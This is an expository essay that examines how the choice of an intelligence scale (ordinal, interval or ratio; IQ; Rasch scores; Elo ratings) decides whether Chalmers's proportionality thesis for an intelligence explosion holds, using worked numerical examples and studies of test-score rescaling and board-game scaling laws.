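# The choice of an intelligence scale in the argument for an intelligence explosion

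## The proportionality thesis and the kinds of measurement scale

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical series of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, each designing a more intelligent successor, that ends far above human level. The idea dates from the 1960s, and the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for it premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010). The argument depends most on his proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Judging whether two increases are proportionate requires measuring both numerically, and researchers have no agreed way of doing so. Candidate measures include IQ scores, chess-style ratings, computing power and the length of task that a system can complete. These scales differ in what their zero and unit represent, and therefore in whether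 "10% more intelligent" has a meaning.

### From Good's argument to Chalmers's

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

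Good used no measure of intelligence and gave no rate of gain. His argument relies only on comparisons of which machine is better at designing machines. These comparisons are not enough to establish that human intelligence would end up *far* behind, because each machine could design a better one while the improvements shrink so quickly that the series never gets far past its starting point. The conclusion also requires the improvements to be large enough, which is a quantitative claim.

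Chalmers closes the gap by requiring a minimum step in intelligence. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for artificial intelligence beyond the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He assumes for now that some measure gives every system an intelligence value. He also treats speed as separate from intelligence, so running the same system faster does not make it more intelligent.

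The argument from AI+ to AI++ is then an induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator, human or artificial. The difference in intelligence between the two is δ (delta), and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. An AIₙ₊₁ is a system that an AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than its creator. The premises run as follows:

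1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above 0, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

It follows that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as war, lack of inclination or deliberate prevention.

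Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 also rests partly on definitions, but it needs the substantive claim that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create. Chalmers called this claim a proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

A system's design ability can be defined as the intelligence score of the best system it could create. The claim is then that a system ahead by at least δ in intelligence is also ahead by at least δ in design ability. Suppose AI₀ has created AI₁, which scores δ higher. AI₁ can then create a system that scores at least δ higher than anything AI₀ could create, including AI₁ itself. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and each later system, so after n steps the score is at least nδ above where it began. The claim uses the same intelligence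 scale for the designer and the product, so a change of scale alters both numbers.

### A difference or a ratio

On the next page of the 2010 paper, Chalmers suggests taking δ as a ratio of intelligences instead, with AI++ at some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. He does this to rule out the objection that premise 2 may be true but no number of increases of δ would add up to the distance between AI+ and AI++. (The change is hardly necessary on a scale of ordinary numbers, since a fixed positive amount, added often enough, exceeds any finite value.) From there on he argues in percentages. In his example of how the thesis might fail, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, and then 2.5%. The formal version of the argument, which replaces intelligence with an unspecified cognitive capacity, also defines δ as a ratio.

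In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers went back to measuring increases in intelligence as differences. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that the definition of δ already rules out such a series, because every system in the line must exceed its creator by at least that fixed positive amount. He restated the thesis to say that, among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. But he used percentages again a page or so later, when he discussed a parody of Good's argument in which a "superteacher" trains still better teachers. He remarked that one teacher may be 10% better than another without being able to make pupils who are 10% better at teaching.

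Whether δ is a difference or a ratio matters a great deal. Suppose that AI₀ scores 100 and AI₁ scores 110. If δ is a difference, it is 10 points, and the fiftieth successor scores at least 600. If δ is a ratio, it is 1.1, and the fiftieth successor scores at least about 11,700. Reaching 100 times the starting score takes 990 generations if δ is a difference and 49 if it is a ratio. Chalmers allows that the thesis need only hold for a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred, provided that this many increases of δ are enough for superintelligence. A hundred generations are ample if each multiplies the score by 1.1, but if each adds 10 points, the thesis guarantees a score of only 1,100, eleven times the starting score.

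His definition of AI++ is ambiguous in the same way. As an illustration, a mouse might score 10 and the most intelligent human 100. A system as far beyond the human as the human is beyond the mouse would then score 190 if "as far" refers to differences, and 1,000 if it refers to ratios.

The two readings also require different kinds of scale. If gains in intelligence are measured as differences, ten points must be the same gain at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If they are measured as ratios, the scale must also have a zero that stands for no intelligence at all, since otherwise "1.1 times as intelligent" describes only the numbers on the scale.

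Chalmers conceded part of this difficulty. If the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, he wrote, "there will almost certainly be a rescaled intelligence measure", perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore confined the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones. The concession drew little comment. In his 2012 reply to 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper, Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on that thesis.

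The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, reporting on a talk by Chalmers for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objected that nobody can tell AI from AI+ or AI++ without a quantitative measure of intelligence. The objection is fair for AI++ but too strong for AI+, because "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" requires only that intelligence can be ranked.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

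Psychologists had faced the same problem much earlier. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured, and in 1940 its 19 members still disagreed widely. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, suggested that they were really disagreeing about what "measurement" means. He defined it in the broadest sense, as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and classified scales by how their numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

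Temperature illustrates the kinds of scale that matter here. Someone with no thermometer, who can only feel which of two rooms is warmer, can number rooms in order of warmth, but 1, 2, 3 would work no better than 1, 4, 9 or 1, 50, 51. This is an ordinal scale, which represents only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good. Stevens gave the hardness of minerals as the classic example.

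Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, on which differences between values can be compared but ratios depend on an arbitrary zero. Three rooms at 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are at 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The steps between them are equal on both scales, at 10 degrees Celsius or 18 degrees Fahrenheit each. But the second room is at "twice" the temperature of the first in Celsius and 1.36 times in Fahrenheit. Differences remain comparable if all the values on an interval scale are multiplied by a positive constant and another constant is added, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Calendar dates also form an interval scale.

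Absolute temperature, in kelvins, has a true zero. The first two rooms are at about 283 and 293 kelvins, so the second is about 3.5% hotter, and changing the size of the unit would not alter that figure. Absolute temperature, length and weight are all measured on ratio scales, which can be converted only by multiplying by a positive constant, as from inches to feet.

| Kind of scale | Permitted change | Examples | Order has a meaning | Equal gains have a meaning | "10% more" has a meaning |
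|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Yes | No | No |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Kelvins, length, weight | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Stevens also gave a practical test. If one can add a constant to every value and the scale still works, it is not a ratio scale. If one can also square or cube the values, it is not an interval scale either. He held that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales designed to approximate interval scales, and that they need not define zero intelligence. That position works for comparing people with one another, but it is much less suited to an argument in which one system is 1.1 times, or 100 times, as intelligent as another.

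Statisticians have disputed this classification from the beginning. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that it had dominated statistical method in the social sciences for almost 50 years, and that people building it into statistical software ignored the classical criticisms. Much of the dispute concerns which statistics an analyst may calculate from which data. Stevens himself admitted that averages of merely ordinal scores often lead to fruitful results. The proportionality thesis has a narrower problem. Moving the zero of a scale changes the percentages calculated on it, and this follows from simple algebra whether or not one accepts the classification.

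### When a numerical statement has a meaning

In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1959) used the classification to state a rule that a numerical statement is empirically meaningful only if every permissible change of scale leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" fails this test because it gives no unit, and it is true in kilograms but false if the unit is the mass of the sun. "The mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" passes because it is true in any unit.

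In one of his examples, a psychologist has a test whose scores only rank people by intellectual ability, and proposes that whoever has the higher score for their age has the higher IQ. Suppose a child of 7 scores 3 and a child of 12 scores 7. Divided by age, the scores are 0.43 and 0.58, so the older child is ahead. But if the scores only rank people, the psychologist could equally well have written 6 in place of 3. The order of the two children on the test would be the same, but the quotients would be 0.86 and 0.58, and the younger child would be ahead. Whether the hypothesis holds for this pair therefore depends on the psychologist's arbitrary choice of numerals.

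Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, discussed a statement much like "10% more intelligent", namely that the ratio of today's maximum temperature to yesterday's is 1.10. They pointed out that this has no clear empirical meaning until someone names the scale. If the maxima are 22 and 20 degrees Celsius, the ratio is 1.10 in Celsius, 1.05 in Fahrenheit and less than 1.01 in kelvins. The ratio between two temperature differences, however, is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

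A false statement can still pass the rule. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes Roberts (1985), who observes that "I weigh more than the elephant in the zoo" is meaningful because it is false on every acceptable scale of weight.

If intelligence scores are ordinal, an order-preserving rescaling can change whether either reading of the proportionality thesis is true. The difference reading requires at least an interval scale, and the ratio reading requires a ratio scale. Even on a ratio scale, the two readings can give different results. If successive machines score 100, 110, 120 and 130, each gains 10 points over the last, but the percentage gains fall from 10% to 9.1% and then 8.3%.

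### Four machines on three scales

Suppose four machines score 100, 110, 121 and 133.1 on some test of intelligence, and each machine after the first is the best that the previous one could design. The second machine is then 10% more intelligent than the first, and its best design (the third machine) is 10% more intelligent than the first machine's best design (the second machine). Design ability has risen in proportion to intelligence, and it does so again at the next step.

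The examiners now decide to publish their results in another form. They may take the natural logarithm of every score, or divide every score by ten and raise e (about 2.718) to the result. Both functions keep the machines in the same order.

| Published score | Values for the four machines | Gains in per cent | Gains as differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 100; 110; 121; 133.1 | 10; 10; 10 | 10; 11; 12.1 |
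| Natural logarithm of the score | 4.605; 4.700; 4.796; 4.891 | 2.07; 2.03; 1.99 | 0.0953; 0.0953; 0.0953 |
| exp(score/10) | 22,026; 59,874; 179,872; 603,198 | 172; 200; 235 | 37,848; 119,998; 423,326 |

On the logarithmic scale, a 2.07% gain in intelligence brings only a 2.03% gain in design ability, and then 1.99%. These are diminishing returns, which Chalmers regarded as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. On the exponential scale, a 172% gain in intelligence brings a 200% gain in design ability, and then 235%, so the gains accelerate. The machines and their order are the same in all three cases.

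The last column shows how the two readings of δ are related. A logarithm turns equal ratios into equal differences, so the line of machines that gains a steady 10% on the original scale gains a steady 0.0953 on the logarithmic one. A report of exponential progress and a report of linear progress may therefore describe the same machines. The difference reading also depends on the scale. If the examiners take the logarithm a second time, the differences shrink too, to 0.0205, 0.0201 and 0.0197, and the second step already falls short of δ.

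Simpler changes than taking a logarithm can also alter the percentages. Even if the test is a good interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal gains, the examiners can still add 100 points to everyone's score, which makes the percentage gains 5.0, 5.2 and 5.5%. If they subtract 50 points instead, the gains are 20, 18.3 and 17.0%. The first set looks like acceleration and the second like diminishing returns, although the two scales differ only in their zero point.

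Opponents of the argument depend on the choice of scale as much as its defenders do. For example, if the first machine scores 100 and successive generations improve by 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time, the scores never pass a ceiling of about 121.4. But if each machine is rescored as 100 divided by the distance between its old score and the ceiling, the first four machines score 4.7, 8.8, 17.0 and 33.5. The new scores nearly double with each generation and grow without limit. Neither set of scores shows whether a machine near the old ceiling is far above human level, because that depends on what the machine can do.

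The same applies to Chalmers's evidence for the thesis. He expects a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence to lead to an increase of much more than 10% in the next generation. Even among humans, he argues, relatively small differences in design capacity lead to large differences in what people design. For example, Turing's work led to the computer, while an average person's work leads to nothing of comparable importance. This argument compares a difference between two people with a difference between two artefacts, and calling the first small and the second large requires a scale that covers both.

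How damaging the concession about rescaling is depends on the kind of scale. The logarithm of a score is an equally good measure only if the score conveyed nothing but order. A tree that doubles in height has doubled even though the logarithm of its height has not, because length has a true zero and taking logarithms is not a permitted change of scale. Stevens held that only ratio scales properly allow a logarithmic transformation, as with decibels, but there the logarithm is a second way of recording a quantity whose ratios are already fixed. If intelligence scores are ordinal, the concession therefore defeats any claim about proportionate gains as such. It would matter much less if someone could show that a certain zero and a certain unit reflect facts about the systems themselves.

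A weaker remedy is to rewrite the statement so that it spells out the constants that depend on the choice of measurement. Dzhafarov points out in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* that this works for any logically unambiguous statement that fails the rule. "Today is 10% hotter in Celsius" becomes "today's temperature is 10% further above the freezing point of water than yesterday's was", which is just as true in Fahrenheit. Similarly, if differences on the test are comparable, "10% more intelligent" can become "10% further ahead of a certain reference system". The statement then has a meaning, but it is about distance from that reference system. The proportionality thesis would be of interest in this form only if there were some reason for the ability to design machines to depend on that distance rather than on the distance from some other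 point.

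## IQ: a score built from ranks

IQ is the most familiar number for human intelligence. Test publishers calculate it from how a person's test score ranks among those of people the same age, so it gives their order but not the size of the differences in their intelligence. This makes IQ less suitable than it seems for a version of the proportionality thesis based on distance above a reference system, even though the average person of the same age is an obvious reference point.

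### From raw scores to IQs

A publisher first gives the test to a large sample of people and divides the sample into age groups. Within each group, the publisher ranks the raw scores and works out what share of the group scored below each one. The last step is to find the point on a normal curve (the bell curve) with the same share below it. The publisher sets the mean of the curve at 100 and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15. Someone who outscores a share p of their age group therefore receives

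IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean one must go on a normal curve to have the share p below. A person ahead of 74.8% of the group is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean and has an IQ of 110.

Raw scores affect IQ only through their order. If the examiners gave triple marks for the hardest questions and nobody's rank changed, every IQ would stay the same. The scoring procedure also creates the bell shape, and would do so from almost any distribution of raw scores.

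The "intelligence quotient" was originally a child's mental age divided by their actual age, multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. This formula doesn't work for adults, because average scores stop rising with age and a very able adult scores above the average of every age group. Test publishers later switched to scores based on ranks, but kept the name and the average of 100.

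### What "10% more" amounts to

An IQ of 110 is 10% above the mean only because the mean is 100. If the publisher used a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would score 567, 13% above the mean. The four people below have IQs that match the scores of the four machines in the earlier example.

| IQ | Gain in per cent | Score with mean 500 and deviation 100 | Gain in per cent | One person in how many scores higher | Gain in per cent |
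|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 500 | – | 2.0 | – |
| 110 | 10 | 567 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 98 |
| 121 | 10 | 640 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 213 |
| 133.1 | 10 | 721 | 12.6 | 73 | 491 |

The gains are steady in IQ points, shrink slightly on the second scale, and accelerate when measured by rarity. All three columns of scores come from the same ranks. A publisher could also report scores as standard deviations from the mean. The average person would then score 0, so no score could be expressed as a percentage above average.

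### Whether ten points are always the same gain

If ten IQ points represented the same gain in intelligence everywhere on the scale, δ could be a difference between scores, and the proportionality thesis would not need percentages.

The psychologist Joel Michell has long objected that his colleagues assume intelligence is a quantity and build tests without checking. On his account, an attribute is a quantity only if its degrees add up as lengths do, where two rods laid end to end match a third. Whether intelligence has this structure is an empirical question, and the normal curve of IQ scores is not evidence that it does, because the test's publisher chose that curve.

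The usual reply comes from item response theory, which estimates a person's ability from which questions they answer correctly, and not only from their rank. Its simplest version is the Rasch model. If a person has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the probability p of a correct answer satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds by 2.718 on every question. It would raise a person's chance of success from 50% to 73% on one question and from 10% to 23% on a harder one. Because a unit always multiplies the odds by the same factor, some psychometricians regard Rasch scores as an interval scale.

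Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, raised an objection in 1975 that most psychometricians accept. Replacing θ with any increasing function of it, and adjusting the formula to match, gives a model that fits the answers exactly as well. For example, if A = e^θ and D = e^b, the Rasch model becomes p = A / (A + D), and its prediction for each person and question is unchanged. Equal differences in θ become equal ratios in A.

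The Rasch model gives "10% more" some meaning. If A rises by 10%, the odds of success rise by 10% on every question, so a person with a 50% chance now has a 52.4% chance. If the model fits, this is a definite claim about the test, but it does not settle whether the amount of intelligence is the odds or their logarithm. The model also depends on people being somewhat inconsistent. If everyone solved every question up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, their answers would give only an order.

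### How far rescaling can change a result

In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, the economists Bond and Lang (2012; journal version 2013) checked how much this problem matters in practice. They used data from school reading tests, which raise the same problem as IQ tests. Earlier work by Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt had found that the test score gap between black and white American children is modest when they enter kindergarten and widens sharply in the first years of school.

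Bond and Lang used two national surveys. One supplied about 2,800 scores per grade on the Peabody Individual Achievement Test (PIAT), and the other, the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K), followed 11,414 children. They measured the gap as the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade. Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves this figure unchanged, so any change in the results must come from stretching some parts of the scale more than others.

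They then searched by computer for rescalings that kept the children in the same order but made the gap grow as little or as much as possible. For the ECLS-K, and for the most predictive scale on each test, they used sixth-degree polynomials and rejected any that changed the order.

| Test and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIAT, original scale | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
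| PIAT, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| PIAT, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| PIAT, best prediction | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| ECLS-K, original scale | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| ECLS-K, best prediction | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

The PIAT gap more than doubles on the original scale and nearly disappears on another. One could object that the extreme scales are artificial, since on the PIAT they consist of nearly constant scores separated by large jumps. Bond and Lang therefore also looked for the scales on which an early test best predicts a later one, shown in the table as "best prediction". On the PIAT, this scale differs only modestly from the original, yet the gap shrinks slightly instead of growing. On the ECLS-K, about a quarter of the growth disappears, and the rest all comes after first grade.

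One of their results hardly depended on the scale. After they controlled for a few measures of family background, the ECLS-K gap at kindergarten entry disappeared or slightly favoured black children on all four scales.

The ECLS-K also shows why comparisons across a wide range are fragile. About 95% of children entering kindergarten scored below the lowest third-grade score. The two grades therefore occupy almost separate stretches of the scale, and a rescaling can squeeze one while stretching the other. A series of machines, each well ahead of the last, is a more extreme case because no two generations overlap at all. An argument about successive gains in intelligence relies entirely on change scores. Bond and Lang quote a 1966 warning by the psychologist Thorndike that unequal units usually do little harm in "rough and ready" studies of relationships but are much more serious for something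 as fragile as a change score.

Tying a scale to an outside standard can give some reason to choose it over others. In a follow-up paper, Bond and Lang rescaled the scores by how much education children with those scores went on to complete, and the gap was then large and roughly constant across grades. But the scale also depends on which standard is used. As they point out in the earlier paper, tying test scores to wages gives a different scale from tying them to the logarithm of wages.

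### Reaction time

The educational psychologist Arthur Jensen wanted to replace test scores with a quantity that has a zero and a unit. In *Clocking the Mind*, Jensen (2006) proposed measuring how long people take to respond to a light or a sound in very simple tasks, which seldom take more than a second or two. He considered most psychological measurement ordinal, whereas time is a ratio scale. In *The theory of intelligence and its measurement*, Jensen (2011) added that the age-normed scale of IQ tests severely limits their use in studying the physical basis of cognitive differences.

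Reaction times allow comparisons that IQ scores do not. If one person responds in 300 milliseconds and another in 270, the second takes 10% less time, whether we measure in milliseconds or seconds. Reaction times also let us compare how much people differ, relative to their average, on simple and complex tasks. Jensen argued that they differ more on complex tasks, and that only a ratio scale can show this.

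Jensen reported that reaction times correlate with general mental ability as tests measure it, but the correlation does not give intelligence the zero or the unit of the time scale. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is also on a ratio scale and follows temperature far more closely than reaction time follows IQ, yet a column 10% taller does not mean that the room is 10% hotter. The proposal fails outright for machines, since a simple circuit can respond to a light thousands of times faster than a person, and nobody would call it thousands of times as intelligent. In any case, Chalmers's argument treats speed as separate from intelligence.

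Even a measurement in seconds does not always capture the process of interest. In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Frans Donders tried to measure how long choosing takes by subtracting a person's simple reaction time from their reaction time in a task with several possible responses. Critics replied that the total need not be the sum of the times for each mental step, so the difference between the two times, though accurately measured, has no clear interpretation.

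### Above the human range

An IQ is a rank within a population, so the size of the population limits how high the scale goes. If an age group in the publisher's sample has 200 members, the top scorer is one in 200, which corresponds to an IQ of about 139. Higher scores require extrapolation. If the publisher could test all roughly eight billion people alive and rank them together, the top score would be about 195.

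A machine that outscores everyone ranks above the whole population, and the formula gives no finite IQ for that rank. The same is true of a second machine that far outscores the first. IQ therefore cannot distinguish AI+ from the AI++ that the intelligence explosion is supposed to produce.

Including the machines in the population makes the problem worse. Suppose someone runs ten billion copies of a superintelligent system and ranks them together with eight billion people. If tied copies share the middle rank, each has an IQ of about 109, and the average human drops from 100 to about 88 without having changed. Writers who assign IQs to machines usually avoid this by extrapolating from something else, such as the logarithm of computing power, but their numbers are then no longer based on ranks. An item response model can also give scores above the best human's if the test includes harder questions,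 but those scores depend on the choice of questions and on the formula that links them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a related worry about Chalmers's argument. He worried that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be so human-centred that it would distort what it measured. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so the conclusion would still be enormously significant. That is a fair defence of the measure's importance. But IQ is human-centred in a more literal way, because its unit is the spread of human scores, and the importance of the result doesn't make that unit apply to systems outside the spread.

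Chalmers used IQ points in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting because ordinary trends would eventually produce the same increase in intelligence. One of these trends is the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade. The rise shows up only when people today are scored against older norms, since each new set of norms returns the average to 100. Chalmers answered that Hanson was ignoring the time involved. He wrote that the most to hope for within centuries is the level of AI+, and added in brackets "90 IQ points in 300 years?".

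Thirty decades at three points each would add 90 points and bring the average person to 190 on today's norms. Only about one person in a billion now scores higher, or roughly eight people alive today, so Chalmers's comparison with AI+ is reasonable as a statement about rank. But he also allowed that the Flynn effect might lead to AI++ "given enough time", and IQ points cannot express this. A thousand years at the same rate would bring the average to 400. On the normal curve, about one person in 10⁸⁸ scores higher than that, and a population that large could not exist. A mouse also has no IQ, so nobody can work out how many points would put a system as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice.

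Hanson's other trend was the growth of civilisation's total capacity, and he and Chalmers disagreed mainly about its speed. Hanson held that this capacity had risen by something like the distance from mouse to human over the last 100,000 years, and that faster growth could repeat the rise within centuries. Chalmers saw no argument for such an acceleration. Hanson's figures for faster growth were doubling times for population and economic output. Both quantities have a true zero, and converting either into a distance between a mouse and a human requires a further assumption.

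### Turing and the average person

In Chalmers's example of Turing and the computer, a relatively small difference between two designers leads to a large difference between their designs. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this the observational argument. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he objects that it samples growth at a single point. That point also favours the argument, because researchers in the early days of computing had not yet used up the easy ideas. A sceptic can accept the example and still expect later improvements in designers to bring smaller improvements in designs.

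Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of equivocating between intelligence and the capacity to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. Chalmers could reply by talking only about design capacity, but Thorstad sees two problems. Turing's machines had no obvious capacity to design anything. And it is not clear that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, because his work is evidence that he was far better.

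This last objection raises the question of which scale makes the first difference small and the second large. IQ cannot be that scale. If Turing had an IQ of 160, to take an illustrative figure, his score would be 60% above average, or 80% above average on the scale with a mean of 500, and he would be ahead of all but one person in about 32,000. None of these figures is obviously small. An early computer has no IQ, so the second difference cannot be measured on this scale.

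A scale that also covers animals might make the human difference small. If a mouse scores 10, an average person 95 and Turing 100, Turing is only about 5% ahead of the average person. But an early computer could do little except calculate, so it might score only 1 for general intelligence, with 0 for no machine. The two designs, an early computer and no machine, then differ by one point, while the designers differ by five. The ratio between the designs' scores is infinite, but so is the ratio between any machine that scores above zero and no machine.

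A third possible scale is historical importance. On this scale, the difference between the computer and nothing is very large, but so is the difference between Turing and the average person. The comparison seems impressive because Turing's lead is "small" on a scale where all humans are close together and the computer's is "large" on a scale of consequences, but the proportionality thesis needs one scale for both.

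A weaker version of Chalmers's point holds on any scale. Turing could design something that most people could not, and a modest difference in test scores may go with a very large difference in what people achieve. This is a good reason to expect slightly better AI systems to have large effects. It is much weaker evidence that each system would design a successor more intelligent by the same proportion. Turing's example can't show that this would happen, because his machines designed no successors.

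## Elo ratings and capability indices: scores built from wins and passes

IQ stops working above the best human because it depends on how many people a person outscores. Ratings based on contests have no such limit, since a machine that beats every human can still play other machines. Chess players have used these ratings for decades, and a similar statistical model now turns AI test results into a single index of capability. A given lead on such a scale corresponds to definite odds of winning a game or passing a test, so its points have a clearer meaning than IQ points. But a percentage increase in a rating still has no clear meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

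### From odds to ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the Elo rating for chess. It fits a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which gives each player a positive number γ (gamma), called strength. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so a player of strength 3 wins three games for every one lost to a player of strength 1. In general, player i beats player j with probability

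γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to their strength and a single draw decides the game. The formula is the second version of the Rasch model, A / (A + D), with an opponent in place of a test question.

The Elo rating R is a logarithm of strength:

R = 400 × log₁₀ γ + constant

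The constant is arbitrary, because adding the same number of points to every rating only multiplies every strength by the same factor and leaves the odds as they were. Predictions depend on the gap between two ratings. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, player i's expected score against player j is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
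| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Suppose a player's Elo rating rises from 2000 to 2200, an increase of 10%. If the chess federation adds 1000 points to everyone's rating, the same improvement takes the player from 3000 to 3200, an increase of 6.7%. The player's strength multiplies by 3.16 in both cases. Elo is therefore an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, and a percentage change in an Elo rating has no meaning.

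Strength looks more like a ratio scale. A player whose strength rises by 10% has 10% better odds against every opponent and gains about 17 Elo points.

Chalmers's two readings of δ can also agree here. If each machine in a series is rated 100 Elo points above its predecessor, it is 1.78 times as strong, so requiring a fixed difference in Elo is the same as requiring a fixed ratio in strength. A fixed ratio in Elo requires the ratio in strength to grow. In a series rated 2000, 2200, 2420 and 2662, each rating is 10% higher than the last, and the machines' expected scores against their immediate predecessors rise from 76% to 78% and then 80%.

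### Linear or exponential progress in chess

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the Elo scale causes confusion in research on AI progress. Some papers claim that chess programs, unlike AI in other fields, improve only linearly. Their ratings have risen roughly linearly, but their odds against a fixed opponent multiply by a steady factor, so one could equally say that they are improving exponentially. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better, although he identifies one kind of growth that persists when strength is converted to Elo.

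As an illustration, take a chess program that starts at 2000 and gains 50 points a year.

| Year | Elo rating | Strength (start = 1) | Expected score against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | 2800 | 100 | 99% |
| 24 | 3200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Progress is linear in the second column, exponential in the third, and almost stopped by year 16 in the last, although all three columns describe the same games.

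The best scale depends partly on what the user wants from the program. Fogelson and colleagues show how much the scale can matter by comparing a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. On a measure with an upper limit, such as the win rate against a certain opponent, the poorer developer eventually catches up, because both approach 100%. On an unlimited measure, such as strength, the gap can last forever. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the most powerful chess computer offers no advantage to someone who only wants to do that, though it still helps someone who wants to beat other chess computers.

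### Strength and computing power in board games

Researchers have measured how much better programs play several board games as computing power grows, and the results look quite different in Elo and in strength. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces to try to connect opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, an algorithm that trains a network on games it plays against itself. At each move in these games, a search through possible continuations improves on the network's own choice.

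Jones varied the size and training time of the networks and used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved about 2,800 versions during training and calculated their ratings from 1,024 games between each pair. Ratings stayed near the level of random play until a network was trained with a minimum amount of computing power. They then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computing power and levelled off at perfect play.

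Jones also expressed the slope as a win rate, with a player that has twice its opponent's computing power winning about two thirds of the games. He noticed that a simple game gives the same win rate if each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins. He suggested that a Hex player might have a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power, with the better strategy winning, but he thought the similarity might be a coincidence.

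Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, converted results of this kind from Elo into strength. If the rating rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in computing power C, then

γ ∝ C^α

where α is that number of points divided by 400. They remarked that such power laws had sometimes gone unnoticed because researchers reported Elo, on which they appear as straight lines against the logarithm of computing power. Jones's Hex data give an α of roughly 1.3, while his two-thirds rule corresponds to an α of exactly 1.

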